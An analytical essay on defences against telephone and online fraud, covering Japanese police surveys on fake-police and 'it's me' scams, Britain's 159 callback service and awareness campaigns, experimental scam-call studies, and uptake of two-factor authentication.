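In a police survey in Iwate, most respondents knew about the rise in fraud calls from abroad, but few had applied to have foreign calls blocked. In December 2025 the police questioned 200 members of a panel that advises the prefecture, and 152 replied. Of these, 138 knew that fraud calls from foreign numbers were surging, but only 43 knew of the centre where landline owners can have foreign calls blocked for free, and only 7 had applied to it. Another 70, having just read about the block in the questionnaire, said they would like to apply. The police didn't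 report how many of them did.

### Reasons for doing nothing

The 664 people in Osaka who took no precautions could give more than one reason. About 30% didn't know which precautions worked, 29% saw no need for any, and 22% thought a fraudster was unlikely to ring them. A quarter had no particular reason. Only 5% cited cost, and 7% said precautions were too much bother.

Men in both age groups most often said they saw no need for precautions, while women in their sixties most often said they didn't know what would work. A campaign could help these women by recommending a single precaution and explaining how to set it up. It would have more trouble with the men, who believe the advice is meant for other people.

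In Saitama, 43% of people who took no precautions said they had never had a fraud call, and 16.5% said they would never fall for one. One in five said they could tell who was calling by the voice, rising to nearly one in three among people aged 70 and over. Relying on the voice is riskier now that voices can be cloned, but it was already a poor defence, because a stranger could explain an unfamiliar voice by claiming to have a polyp.

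Politeness also keeps some people from using an answering machine. Iwate police asked 39 people who had one but didn't always leave it on to explain why. Seventeen thought it was rude to the caller, twenty said it was a nuisance, and eleven didn't know how to set it. An awareness campaign that dwells on losses doesn't address the worry about offending friends. A recorded greeting that apologises and explains that the police recommend the machine might help more.

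### What the victims already knew

Aichi police (2022) surveyed people who had lost money to telephone fraud in 2021, and 628 replied. Among the victims of "it's me" fraud, 92.5% had already known about the method. A smaller survey, Yamanashi police's *アンケート結果* (2024), covered all 65 people who reported such losses in the prefecture in 2023. Four in five said they had known telephone fraud well, but 77% had not considered it at all when the call came. Half had never discussed it with their family, and none owned a phone with a warning device.

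Victims' answers alone can't show that awareness is useless, even though these figures look bad for awareness campaigns. Suppose that 95,000 people in a town of 100,000 know about a fraud, and that knowing about it cuts the risk of falling for it from 2% to 1%. There would be 950 victims who knew about the fraud and 100 who didn't. About 90% of victims would have known about it, because nearly everyone in the town did.

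To judge the effect of knowing, one also has to ask people who were not victims. If v is the share of victims who knew about the fraud and p is the share of the population who did, then:

relative risk = [v / (1 − v)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

The result is the risk to people who know of a fraud method divided by the risk to people who don't. With v from Aichi's victims and p from Osaka's residents, it is 0.86 for "it's me" fraud, a reduction in risk of only 14%. For refund fraud it is 0.29, a reduction of 71%. In refund fraud, a caller posing as an official sends the victim to a cash machine to collect a refund, then talks them through a transfer to the fraudster. About 65% of Aichi's victims had known of this method, compared with 87% of the Osaka panel.

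These estimates are very rough, because they compare different prefectures in different years, and people on an internet panel may be better informed than older people in general. If the true value of p for "it's me" fraud were two points lower, the benefit would disappear. But the contrast between the frauds makes sense, because anyone who knows that cash machines never pay refunds can tell at once that a call offering one is a fraud, while a mother who knows that fraudsters pose as sons still can't tell from that whether the caller is her son.

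Kitamura reports a better comparison from 2018, in which the National Police Agency questioned people who had lost money to a caller posing as a relative and three groups who had received such a call but lost no money.

| What happened | People | Knew of the fraud | Had been sure they would not fall for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money | 354 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Believed the caller, but bank, delivery or shop staff stepped in | 187 | 97.3% | 78.0% |
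| Believed the caller, but family saw through it | 130 | 96.2% | 71.5% |
| Saw through the call alone | 428 | 97.9% | 56.8% |

Victims and people who saw through the call hardly differed in their knowledge of the fraud. About 11 of the victims and 9 of the others had never heard of it, too few to show whether ignorance is dangerous. The two groups differed much more in confidence. Of the victims who had not expected to be caught, 57% said they had trusted themselves to recognise a relative's voice or a lie. Having just lost their savings, some may remember being surer than they were. Even so, a campaign that leaves people feeling well informed might not make them any safer.

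Victims differ far more clearly from other people in whether they leave an answering machine on. Saitama police's leaflet for families, *被害にあわれる方の特徴*, counts 1,332 frauds that began with a call to a landline. The machine was off in 928 of them, on in 199 where the victim picked up anyway, and absent in the other 205. It was therefore on in about 18% of the cases where the victim had one. In the prefecture's survey, 71% of people aged 70 and over who had a machine said they always left it on, though some of them still picked up.

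Part of this gap must come from respondents who exaggerated, and people who leave the machine on are probably more careful in other ways too. Only a randomised trial could separate the effect of the machine from the effect of being careful, and none of these surveys and police counts comes from one. Japanese police already visit homes to give advice, so they could offer to switch on the machine in a random half of those homes and compare losses a year later.

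The campaign may well have achieved more than surveys of victims suggest. In the 2020 national survey, nearly 80% of those who had received a fraud call recognised the fraud during the call, and only 0.5% of all respondents had been deceived and lost money. It is impossible to say how much of this is due to the police. Fraudsters can also tolerate a high failure rate, because another call costs them almost nothing.

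### From grandsons to police officers

In late August 2026 a man claiming to be from the central post office phoned a woman in her fifties in Ota, a ward of Tokyo, and told her that a parcel sent in her name contained illegal drugs. INTERNET Watch's *「警察のサイトで逮捕状を確認して」は詐欺！ 本物そっくりの偽サイトに注意* (2026) reports that he directed her to a fake Tokyo police website, which led to a video call with a supposed officer. A family code word would not have helped her, because the caller did not claim to be a relative.

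Fake-police fraud has overtaken the original version. The Japan Times (2025) describes callers who threaten people with arrest unless they transfer all their assets online for investigators to inspect. Many of the gangs work from abroad. People in their twenties and thirties made up nearly 40% of the cases in the first seven months of 2025, whereas victims of the old fraud were almost all elderly. According to Miyazaki Prefecture, fake-police fraud was made a separate category from 2026 partly because of this age difference and partly because the callers use video calls and messaging apps. Most cases had previously counted as "it's me" fraud, so figures for that fraud from before 2026 are not comparable with later ones.

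Total losses reached ¥59.7 billion in the first half of 2025, 2.6 times the figure a year earlier and the highest since the statistics began in 2004, according to Tokyo Reporter's *NPA* (2025). The National Police Agency has since widened the category to include investment and romance frauds on social media. Losses for the whole of 2025 were ¥325.7 billion, on what must be the wider definition. That total comes from *【警察から「その振込先は詐欺に使われた口座」と連絡が来たら】11月9日から警察と30金融機関の連携が全国で開始* (2026), a post on the company blog FORSMILE, which relays the agency's monthly figures. The post also gives provisional figures for January to September 2026. The averages here are losses divided by cases.

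| Type of fraud, January–September 2026 | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, through social media | 7,580 | ¥99.1 billion | ¥13.1 million |
| Fake police | 7,334 | ¥84.3 billion | ¥11.5 million |
| False bills | 4,718 | ¥10.8 billion | ¥2.3 million |
| Romance, through social media | 4,005 | ¥36.7 billion | ¥9.2 million |
| "It's me" | 3,143 | ¥11.6 billion | ¥3.7 million |
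| Refunds | 2,311 | ¥5.1 billion | ¥2.2 million |

By the end of October the total for all types had reached ¥286.4 billion, according to FORSMILE's *【「キャッシュカードを確認しに伺います」と電話が来たら】渡さない、暗証番号を教えない、家に入れない* (2026). At that pace, 2026 will end with a record of about ¥340 billion.

FORSMILE's *【ATMでお金が返ってくることは絶対にありません】還付金詐欺は件数が10.0%減ったのに被害額は7.2%増えた* (2026) reports 20.9% more "it's me" cases in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The callers' stories also keep changing. Nagano police's *令和８年７月末の電話でお金詐欺(特殊詐欺)発生傾向（暫定値）* (2026) describes a current version in which the caller says that the son has made money on shares and named his parents to receive the dividend. Parents who are wary of calls about a son in trouble may not recognise this one as fraud.

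Fraudsters also adapt to particular warnings. Many people know never to hand over a bank card, so a fake officer visits and asks the victim to seal her card and a note of its PIN in an envelope that she will keep. He then sends her to fetch her signature stamp and swaps the envelope while she is out of the room. She has followed the rule as she understood it, and she may not open the envelope for days. Cases rose by 30.8% in the first ten months of 2026.

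Most people already know about the fake-police method, but knowing about it gives little protection during the call. Tobila Systems, which sells call blocking, published a survey in September 2026 in which over 90% of respondents knew the method, but about 40% had believed the caller was a real officer. Among respondents in their twenties, about half had believed it. Umebayashi (2026), in *「NTT」名乗る電話、転送先は“警察*, calls the respondents victims, while Forbes JAPAN's *若者こそ危ないニセ警察詐欺、20代の5割が本物と信じる手口* (2026) describes them as people who had received such a call. The second description fits the 40% figure better, because nearly all victims would presumably have believed the caller.

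These callers also try to keep the victim away from anyone who might help. Kagoshima police's *うそ電話詐欺、ＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺被害者等アンケート結果* (2026) covers 81 people, mostly victims of telephone and social-media fraud. Of the 80 who answered whether they had consulted anyone, 58 had not, although nearly nine in ten had someone they could turn to. Some were ashamed or didn't want to worry their children. Others said the caller had threatened to arrest them, or to treat them as accomplices, if they told their family.

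The callback rule still works against a fake police officer. One member of the Iwate panel received a call from someone claiming to be the police, hung up, rang the local station and learned that the call was a fraud. The respondent already knew about this kind of fraud but still found the call hard to judge, and suggested that the police simply tell everyone to hang up and ring the station.

### Measures that need less from the household

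Police have increasingly tried to stop the calls from arriving. Osaka police reported that in 2025 they were urging people to apply for the block on foreign calls and to install security apps on their mobiles. The block suits the current wave of fraud, much of which begins with a call from abroad, but it covers only landlines. Many younger victims don't have one. In Saitama, two-thirds of people in their thirties had no landline.

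Since May 2023 the telephone company NTT East has also waived its charges for displaying callers' numbers and blocking calls from withheld numbers, for customers who are 70 or over or live with someone who is. But only 11 of the 152 respondents in Iwate were using the offer, and 69 had never heard of it. Customers still have to find out about it and apply, although NTT East presumably knows who most of its older customers are.

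Some local authorities subsidise security phones, and police in Nagano lend or give out protective devices. When Iwate police asked what would get more people to use security phones, financial help was the most popular answer, with 107 votes, while help with installation got 96. Few people in Osaka gave cost as their reason for doing nothing, so help with installation may well be the better use of the money. It would particularly help people who live alone, of whom 8.4% used a security phone in the Osaka survey, about half the share among people who lived with someone.

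Two comments from the Iwate panel go beyond what the police offer. One respondent proposed selling phones with the security functions on by default. Another had tried to get foreign calls blocked for her mother, who lived alone and was receiving strange calls, but learned that only her mother could apply. The rule protects older people from relatives who might interfere with their telephones, but it also excludes the relatives most likely to apply for them.

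If a fraudster gets through, the payment is the last chance to stop him. Many Japanese banks block or cap cash machine transfers by older customers who have made none for years. These restrictions protect even people who have never thought about fraud, whereas only 53 of the 1,000 people in the Osaka survey had lowered their own limit. An accidental delay can also help. One of the seven people in the Kagoshima survey who escaped without paying said it was because they had struggled with the app.

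Staff can help in the same way. The 187 people in the 2018 study whom a bank clerk, delivery driver or shop assistant had stopped were as well informed and as confident as the victims, and they too had believed the caller. They were saved because they had to deal with another person before the money left, a step that online banking removes. Hyogo police's *令和７年中における特殊詐欺等の情勢について* reports a surge in losses through online banking in 2025, when the average loss in the prefecture nearly doubled to ¥4.37 million, even though more people were seeing through the calls.

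The newest measure requires nothing of households until after they have paid a fraudster. ケータイ Watch's *警察庁、全国30の金融機関と不正口座情報共有へ* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the National Police Agency began sharing details of fraudsters' accounts with 30 banks across the country. The measure grew out of a scheme that Saitama police started in October 2024. When a victim reports a fraud, police give the banks the number of the account that received the money. The banks look for other customers who have paid into it, and police contact those people, who may not yet know that anything is wrong. The first payment has usually gone by then, but victims of fake police or false investments often make several, so the contact may prevent later ones.

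The warning comes from someone who says he is a police officer and wants to talk about the person's bank account. As FORSMILE points out, fraudsters could imitate the warning. People who follow twenty years of advice ought to hang up and ring the station themselves, and the scheme will work best if the officers who call expect this.

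## Hanging up and calling back: Britain's campaigns and the 159 number

To check on a caller claiming to be a police officer, people first have to find the station's real number, often while frightened. Since September 2021, British banks have tried to remove that step for their own customers by letting them dial 159 to reach their bank. Two national campaigns have urged the public to stop and check before paying anyone. The organisers know far more about how many people saw this advice than about how many hung up and called back.

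### Why the second call reaches the right person

The telephone network uses the number a caller dials to decide which line to ring. The number shown on the recipient's screen comes from the caller's end, and networks often pass it on without checking that the caller has any right to use it. A fraudster can therefore make the screen show the number of the recipient's bank or daughter. Faking a number this way doesn't redirect calls made to it, so anyone who hangs up and dials the bank's number will reach the bank.

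Hanging up and calling back works even if the voice and the number are both false. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged scam calls within seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a clone of one person's voice and that person's trusted number. The calls were highly persuasive, and the participants saw no immediate defence except a family code word. They overlooked a simpler defence, which was to hang up and ring the other person's number, because that person's own phone would then have rung. Calling back fails if a fraudster has taken over the number itself, for example by persuading the telephone company to move it to another SIM card, but that is much harder than faking the number on the display.

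### Where calling back fails

Calling back fails if the fraudster supplied the number, because the person is then checking with the impostor. Mobile UK, the mobile networks' trade body, advises people on its *Stop Think Fraud* page to take the number from a bill or statement. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) staged a scam in Chicago, sending older people letters and emails from a government agency that didn't exist. Seventeen people rang the number in the message, and 12 of them went along with the agent who answered. About half of those who picked up when the agent rang them did the same. Seventeen people are too few to be sure of the difference, and people who ring such a number probably half believe the message already.

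Returning a missed call carries the same danger. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, sent recorded scam messages to 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University. Most of the calls went to voicemail, but 112 people rang the number back and heard the same scam. The safe number to call is the one on the bank card or in the address book, because the one in the call history may be the scammer's.

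On some landlines, hanging up doesn't end the call, because the caller can hold the line open. The fraudster waits, perhaps playing a recorded dial tone, while the victim picks up again and dials the bank's real number. An accomplice then answers as the bank. *Top 10 scam calls plaguing the UK*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, advises people to use a different phone or wait at least 15 minutes. Dialling 159 doesn't help, because the victim is still connected to the fraudster whatever number they dial.

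An unanswered call to a relative is only weak evidence for the caller's story. Suppose that one in ten frightening calls in a relative's voice is genuine, and that relatives answer the phone 60% of the time when they are safe and 20% of the time when they are in real trouble. Out of 100 such calls, 36 of the 90 safe relatives and 8 of the 10 in trouble would fail to answer. With these invented numbers, an unanswered phone raises the chance of a real emergency only from 10% to 18%. The next step is to ring someone likely to be with the relative, such as a colleague or flatmate.

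The hardest failure to prevent is when the victim never tries to check who is calling. Fake kidnappers and fake police officers use threats to forbid it. Someone posing as a bank's security team can say that branch staff are under investigation, so the victim no longer trusts them to confirm the call. Campaigns could teach people that a demand for secrecy is itself the sign of a scam, because a real bank has no reason to stop its customers ringing it.

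### The 159 number

The digits 1, 5 and 9 run diagonally across a telephone keypad, which makes them easy to remember in a panic. Stop Scams UK, a group of banks, telephone companies and technology firms, runs the 159 service. According to the group's *159 passes one million calls*, the service covers 99.2% of British current accounts through 21 banking brands.

Use of 159 has grown. Mobile UK (2022) counted over 75,000 calls in the first six months, or about 400 a day. Mobile News' *Shortcode service was set up last September to tackle fraud* put the total at more than 130,000 later in 2022. By the time the total passed a million, people were making over 1,600 calls a day, or slightly more than one a year for every hundred adults in the country. MoneyWeek's *159* still gave the total as "over a million" in March 2026, although that daily rate would add nearly 600,000 calls a year.

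These totals don't measure how many frauds 159 has stopped. Some people ring it during a scam, some ring after they have paid, and others may find it the quickest way to reach their bank. The Co-operative Bank says it has received thousands of fraud-related calls through 159 but gives no breakdown. The banks could easily produce one by having staff record whether the customer had just hung up on someone and whether any money had left the account.

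A few telephone companies had not connected to 159 when Stop Scams UK announced the millionth call, so some people who dialled it would not have got through. Phone companies also charge varying rates for the call. The service covers banks, and there is no equivalent for the tax office or a hospital. Mobile UK nevertheless tells people to use it when a caller claims to be from the police or any other authority. This is sensible because most of these frauds end in a bank transfer, and the bank's staff are likely to recognise the caller's story.

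Martin Lewis, founder of the consumer website MoneySavingExpert, has a version of the rule for calls that might be genuine. He suggests asking which department the caller works in, politely hanging up, and calling back through 159. The customer doesn't have to accuse anyone, and loses only a few minutes if the call was genuine.

### What the advertising changed

The older of the two campaigns, Take Five to Stop Fraud, began in 2016. The banking industry runs it and tells people to "Stop, Challenge, Protect". There seems to be no published evaluation of whether it has changed what people do.

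The government launched its own campaign, Stop! Think Fraud, in February 2024, with billboards and advertisements on television, radio and YouTube. According to the Home Office's *Partner resource portal*, the campaign aims to get more people to pause and check whether a suspicious message is genuine, and to increase the use of two-factor authentication. The slogan includes only the pause, so a person can remember it and still not know whom to ring, whereas the motto for 159, "Stop, hang up, call 159", lists the actions in order.

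*A good start with a missed landing*, a BioCatch blog post that draws on the government's evaluation, reports that the campaign's first phase reached 96% of people and that 65% recalled it when prompted. BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks, so it has an interest in showing that advertising isn't enough. People who recognised the campaign were more likely to say that they stop and think about suspicious messages. That is poor evidence of a change in behaviour, because people who already worry about fraud are more likely to notice advertisements about it, and they had learned that answer from the advertisements.

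The evaluation also included behavioural experiments, which are more informative. People who had just seen the campaign fell for 27% fewer scams, but six weeks later the reduction was only 8%. If the effect fades at a constant rate, then:

reduction after t weeks = 27% × (8 ÷ 27)^(t ÷ 6)

The effect halves about every three and a half weeks, so seeing the campaign once a year would reduce scams by an average of less than 3% over that year. The government's target was to cut fraud by 10%. Advertising alone would achieve that only if everyone saw the campaign about every 12 weeks, or about every six weeks if it affects only the 65% who recall it. BioCatch recommends every four weeks. Two measurements can't establish how the effect fades over time, and a billboard seen from a passing car surely has less effect than material shown to someone in an experiment, so even the six-week schedule is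 probably optimistic.

Falls in national fraud figures can't show whether the campaign worked. Modern Civil Service's *Stop! Think Fraud* (2024), a government blog post from that April, says that fraud had dropped by 13% since the government launched its fraud strategy in May 2023, but nearly all of that time had passed before the campaign's first advertisement appeared.

Between February and April 2025 the Metropolitan Police ran Operation Callback, a local campaign in London against courier fraud, in which someone posing as a police officer or bank employee persuades the victim to hand cash, cards or valuables to a courier. The UK Government's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029* lists 115,000 leaflets, 40 presentations to nearly 2,000 people and 50 call-blocking devices. Every attendee who answered a survey promised to change their behaviour. In the three boroughs where police concentrated their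 efforts, offences that cost the victim money fell by half and losses fell by 67%.

The unanimous promise is very weak evidence, because few people would tell a police officer after a talk on fraud that they planned to carry on as before. The fall in offences deserves more attention, but the strategy doesn't give the number of offences or any figures for comparable boroughs. Police also chose these areas because they were hotspots, and unusually high crime figures tend to fall anyway. Even if the operation caused the drop, the callback advice may not have been responsible, since officers also visited banks, post offices and jewellers, whose staff can question a customer before money or gold changes hands.

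Like the men in Osaka who saw no need for precautions, some people in Britain think the advice is for somebody else. One interviewee in *Behind the screen* (Murray, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) described online fraud as "background noise" that happens to vulnerable people, and added that nobody considers themselves vulnerable. Stop! Think Fraud was due to cover more types of fraud from April 2026, and the Home Office also planned to publicise tools that help people check whether a message or website is genuine. Teaching people to use a tool may avoid some of this resistance, because they don't have to think they are gullible to use it.

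### Letting the bank's app answer

Some banks let customers check a call without calling back. Starling Bank's *Starling launches new in-app tool to combat bank impersonation* (2024) describes a message in its app that shows whether the bank is currently on the phone to the customer. It might read "We're calling you now", "You're on a call with Starling" or "We aren't calling you". The bank has never called most of its customers, and they see "We've never called you".

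The fraudster can fake the number and the voice, but he doesn't control the app's connection to the bank, which carries the message to the customer. The customer can also check while the fraudster is still talking, which avoids the two hardest parts of the callback rule, hanging up and openly disobeying him.

Starling also displays the message on the payment screen, so customers see it just before they send money, even if they have never heard of the feature. This matters because 84% of British adults in Starling's survey already knew about bank impersonation, yet people still lost £78.9 million a year to "safe account" scams, in which someone posing as the bank or the police persuades the victim to move money to protect it. Banks also have a financial reason to build such tools, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a payment.

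A scammer can say that the fraud team's calls don't appear in the app. He can also claim to be a police officer, because the message "We aren't calling you" covers only calls from the bank. Or he might ring the bank on another line while pretending to be the customer, which could make the app report a genuine call unless the bank has guarded against this. The feature doesn't help people who bank by telephone or at a branch. Starling does not appear to have published figures on whether losses have fallen, although it could compare customers who received the feature early with those who received it later.

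### What happens when researchers place the call

Several research teams have made scam calls as experiments, rather than surveying people about what they would do. Yu and colleagues in Chicago and Tu and colleagues in Arizona ran the largest American experiments. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson ran a third, *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, with students at the University of California, Irvine.

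| Experiment | People contacted | Warned in advance? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 644 older people | No | 203 answered or rang in; 106 went along with the agent |
| Tu and colleagues | 3,000 work phones | No | 256 continued after the message; 148 entered digits when asked for part of their Social Security number |
| Harris and colleagues | 234 student volunteers | Yes | 186 answered; 58 gave the information requested |

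The people in Chicago were 86 years old on average and belonged to a long-running study of ageing at Rush University. In late 2021 the researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force", wrote to all 644 participants about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits, and had an agent ring each of them up to twice. Of the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 97 were sceptical and gave no personal information. The other 106 raised no doubts, though about a quarter of them gave no personal information either. Close to 5% of the 644 gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

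Only 15 of those 106 had dementia, so cognitive decline can't explain most of the result. The people who went along with the agent scored 0.3 of a point lower than the sceptics on a seven-point scale of scam awareness. Yu and colleagues expect real fraudsters to do better than their agent, who claimed to be from an invented agency and applied little pressure.

In Arizona, the caller's story mattered more than the voice. Tu and colleagues tested ten versions of a scam call on 300 phones each. A threat of a tax lawsuit from a Washington number may have fooled 2 people, while a message about withheld pay from a university-sounding department may have fooled 21, or 31 when the phone also displayed the department's name. These are estimates, because the researchers didn't record the digits people entered and left out those who later said they hadn't believed the call. The difference between 21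 and 31 is small enough to be chance, although the paper's summary singles out spoofed caller ID as an effective trick. The choice of story had a much clearer effect. Staff who saw through the tax calls mostly said that the tax service would never ring like that.

The students in Irvine had agreed to receive a scam call within three months, and 31% still gave the caller the information requested. The overall rate overstates the harm. Three-quarters of those asked for an email address gave it, but most student addresses were easy to find online. Only one of the 58 students asked for a Social Security number gave it. Students whom the researchers had warned two to three months earlier did about as badly as those warned one to two months earlier, so the warning had either worn off within the first month or never had much effect.

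None of the three papers reports how many people checked the caller independently, as Britain's campaigns encourage them to do. Harris and colleagues counted every hang-up as a failed scam, whether the student was going to ring the registrar or was late for class. Tu and colleagues asked their questions at the end of the same call, before anyone could have checked. They had told the university's security staff about the experiment so that the help desk could deal with reports, and a count of those reports would have been a useful start. The journalism school spotted the scam in under three hours, but it emailed its own staff instead of telling the help desk.

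Because 159 already exists, a British trial could directly measure whether people follow the callback rule. Researchers could teach a random half of the volunteers to use the number, ring all the volunteers posing as their bank, and have the banks log who dials 159 within an hour. Spoken warnings would also be worth including. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 36 blind and 36 sighted people and concluded that people do take notice.

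### The cost of wider suspicion

Not answering the phone is an even simpler defence than calling back, and many people have adopted it. In Chicago, 71% of people didn't answer either of the agent's two calls. A hospital calling from an unfamiliar number to reschedule an operation would presumably have missed many of them too. In Irvine, 48 of the 234 students answered none of up to five calls, even though they had signed up to receive one and were expecting a $15 gift card. There seem to be no good figures on how many calls from hospitals, banks or police go unanswered because people fear fraud, so it is unclear whether campaigns have made the problem worse.

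People also hang up on calls that may be genuine. One older person in Hong Kong, interviewed for *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, received a call from "the government" asking for personal information and hung up for fear of a leak. That was reasonable, but if the call was real, the person would have missed whatever it was about unless they then rang the department. Hanging up is the easier half of the rule, which also requires calling back.

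Distrust can also hurt honest businesses. In a survey for Which?'s *The ripples of fraud*, 73% of people who had experienced a scam gave safety as their main reason for shopping with well-known companies, compared with 59% of people who had not. Some victims may have been cautious already, but several said they gave up on smaller or unfamiliar sellers after a scam.

People can learn about fraud without becoming suspicious of everything. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tested a game about romance scams in a randomised trial with 4,201 adults. Players became better at spotting scams than people given written guidance, and the benefit was still there four weeks later. They were no more suspicious of genuine messages. Scam phone calls are harder to spot because a good impostor may sound exactly like the real bank, so it is still safer to teach people to check every unexpected request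 for money or personal details.

Institutions undermine this lesson whenever they ring a customer and ask for a date of birth or part of an account number "for security" before proving their own identity. In Arizona, some of the people who believed the call said they found it convincing because they were asked for only the last four digits of their Social Security number. In Irvine, 17 of the 33 students asked for their postal address "for verification purposes" gave it, in what looked like an ordinary administrative call.

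The remedy is easy for a bank and only slightly harder for a hospital. Staff who ring the public should ask for no personal details, say which department they work in, and invite the person to call back through the main switchboard or 159. Whoever answers must be able to find the case quickly, because a customer who calls back and spends forty minutes on hold is unlikely to do so again.

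## Two-factor authentication: from option to default to requirement

Websites, like banks, had to deal with impersonators before bank customers did. A password, like a familiar voice, stops proving who someone is once a criminal has a copy of it. Two-factor authentication (2FA) works much like calling back, by checking through a second channel. After the password, the service asks for something a thief is unlikely to have, usually a code sent to the owner's phone. Large websites began offering 2FA around 2011. They can count exactly how many accounts have it switched on, so its spread is far better documented than that of code words or calling back.

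2FA also directly prevents one kind of impersonation, in which the impostor takes over a real account. In 2013 somebody phished the password to the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that President Obama had been injured in a bombing. Share prices plunged. The account had no 2FA, according to *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)*, a review by Das, Faklaris and colleagues (2022) of why people follow or ignore security advice. The impostor didn't need to imitate the agency's style very well, because the message came from its real account.

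### Uptake when it was optional

Twitter, now X, was unusual in publishing how many of its users had 2FA. Cluley (2021) reported in *Despite all the advice, 97.7% of Twitter users have still not enabled* that the share was 2.3% in the second half of 2020. According to X's *Account Security*, it was 2.5% of active accounts in the first half of 2021 and 2.6% in the second, the most recent period on the page. The share therefore rose by only 0.3 percentage points in a year.

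Adoption was also low at other companies. In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues cite a 2015 measurement that found at most 6.4% of Google users had 2FA. Google confirmed in 2018 that the share was still below 10%, and Dropbox reported less than 1% in 2016. All these companies recommended 2FA and offered it for free.

Effort explains part of the reluctance. *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection* (2020), a survey of 902 people, found that fewer people had adopted practices that require repeated effort than practices that run automatically. *Sound-Proof* (2015) compared Google's codes with an effortless system, in which the computer and the phone compare background noise to check that they are in the same room. If 2FA were optional, 19% of participants said they would use Google's codes and 78% said they would use the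 effortless system. If it were compulsory, the shares were 47% and 84%, so compulsion mattered much less when the method took no effort. These figures are stated intentions from a small study by the inventors of the effortless system, and even the 19% is well above the adoption rate in Google's own records.

### Why surveys report so much more

In three of four recent surveys, about four in five people said they use 2FA. AARP surveyed 1,696 American adults in January 2026, and 80% said they enable it. In the same month, 82% of 1,514 Canadians said they turn on two-step verification when a service offers it, according to Scotiabank's *Younger Canadians most confident in spotting AI-scams are also most likely to* (2026). Consumer Reports, Aspen Digital and the Global Cyber Alliance's *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2025) puts use among American adults at 81%. CybSafe's *Oh, Behave!*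 (2025), a survey of 7,000 people in seven countries, puts it at only 41%.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dropbox, 2016 | Users with 2FA on | Under 1% |
| X, second half of 2021 | Active accounts with 2FA on | 2.6% |
| Google, 2018 | Account holders with 2FA on | Under 10% |
| Interac, Canada | People who always or usually enable it | About a third |
| CybSafe, May 2025 | People who use it regularly | 41% |
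| AARP, January 2026 | People who enable it | 80% |
| Consumer Reports, May 2025 | People who use it for any online account | 81% |
| Scotiabank, January 2026 | People who enable it when offered | 82% |

The company records are older, and uptake has certainly risen since. Most of the gap, though, comes from counting different things. The companies count accounts on one service, while the surveys count people, and a person with dozens of accounts needs 2FA on only one of them to answer yes to Consumer Reports. If each account has 2FA with probability p, and a person has n accounts, then:

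share of people with 2FA on at least one account = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10% of accounts have 2FA and each person has 16 accounts, 81% of people could truthfully say they use it. The formula assumes that accounts are independent, which they aren't. Cautious people switch 2FA on everywhere, which lowers the share. Banks and employers often require it, which raises the share and means that many people who say yes never chose it.

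Some of the gap also comes from respondents exaggerating, or at least interpreting the question generously. Surveys about passwords show how much wording matters. Consumer Reports, Aspen Digital and the Global Cyber Alliance report that 65% of Americans use "a unique password across your different accounts", whereas AARP found that 35% use a unique password for every online account. Both surveys drew on the same panel, eight months apart, so neither different samples nor changed habits are likely to explain the 30-point difference. The word "every" probably made respondents think of the exceptions.

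The low figures may understate use. CybSafe reports that 23% of people have never heard of multi-factor authentication, but some of them surely enter a texted code each time they log in to their bank's website, without knowing the term for it. For policy, the most useful figure is the share of important accounts that have 2FA on, which only the companies that provide those accounts can supply.

### What persuasion achieved at Facebook

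Facebook ran the largest experiments on persuading people to switch on 2FA. *Increasing security sensitivity with social proof* (2014) tested social proof, people's tendency to copy what others do. The researchers showed each of 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about three optional features: alerts about new logins, a form of 2FA called Login Approvals, and a way to recover an account through friends. All but one of the announcements mentioned the user's friends. Futurum's *Using Psychology to Increase Online Security*, in which two of the researchers explain the work, gives "108 of your friends use extra security settings" as an example.

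Giving the number of friends who used the features worked best, leading 37% more viewers to look at the features than the plain announcement did. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of viewers had looked after the plain announcement, 13.7% would have looked after this one. Das and colleagues report that people who had seen an announcement that mentioned friends were also more likely to have adopted one of the features a week later and five months later. But among people who looked at the features, the same share adopted one whichever announcement they had seen.

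Social influence can also put people off. Sauvik Das, who worked on the experiment, describes an earlier analysis at Facebook in Dark Reading's *How Us Shady Geeks Put Others Off Security*. People with only a few friends who used 2FA were less likely to use it than similar people with no such friends. His explanation is that the first people to adopt a security tool tend to be people everyone else already considers paranoid. The analysis only compared existing users, so it can't prove that the friends were the cause. But it fits the experiment, in which the announcement worked better on people with more friends who used the features.

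A campaign for code words should therefore be careful with its statistics. Telling New Zealanders that 7% of them have a code word would also tell them that nearly everyone doesn't. The campaign couldn't use Facebook's best message, because no company knows which of a person's friends have a code word. It might be able to use a recommendation from experts instead. In a later experiment that Das and colleagues describe, people chose stricter privacy settings on Facebook when a small group of experts, or the public, suggested them.

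Golla and colleagues tested the wording and design of the prompt on American users who did not have 2FA. Their experiments averaged over 600,000 participants. In the first, nearly 700,000 people each saw one of nine prompts, which paired one of three headlines with one of three short explanations.

The headline "You can increase your protection against account hacking" raised the share of people who clicked to turn on 2FA by 33%, compared with a neutral headline. "Your security is our responsibility" made no clear difference. Explaining that Facebook would ask for a code only for logins from unfamiliar devices raised clicks by 28%. Promising that set-up would take "just a few minutes" had no effect, perhaps because that is longer than most people want to spend.

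These percentages are increases over a very low click rate. The paper's statistical model implies that about 1% of people clicked on the neutral prompt, so a 33% increase is about a third of a percentage point. Three further experiments kept the best wording and changed the design. Adding the person's first name raised clicks by 26%, covering the news feed until the person responded raised them by 22%, and adding a grey "Not Now" button beside the blue "Turn On" button raised them by 11%.

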